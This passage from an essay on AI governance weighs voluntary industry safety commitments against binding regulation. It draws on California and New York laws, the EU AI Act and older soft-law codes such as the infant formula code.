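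*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the developers with doing more on safety than any law required, but rates their voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of its six measures of governance and "strained" on the other two. One of its examples is Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in May 2025, when no outside body could demand an explanation. California's law now requires developers to explain such changes, but doesn't let anyone veto them.

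It is hard to test whether soft law displaces regulation, because nobody can observe the law a legislature would have passed without the soft law. The older codes include examples on both sides. Governments copied the infant formula code into national laws, while trade unions lost interest in a UN code for multinationals once they had the OECD Guidelines. In Europe, Metzinger's fear was at least partly mistaken. The practices he had wanted to prohibit included social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, and the EU banned it in the AI Act five years after he complained.

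American experience gives the critics a better case. California and New York turned the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties, which supports Wildeford's account of how voluntary standards become law, but they let the companies choose their own thresholds. A voluntary code may therefore help a law to pass while keeping its requirements close to what the industry has already accepted. The EU has gone further by combining a binding law with a code that officials can update. This meets much of Marchant's concern about speed without leaving the basic duties to the companies.
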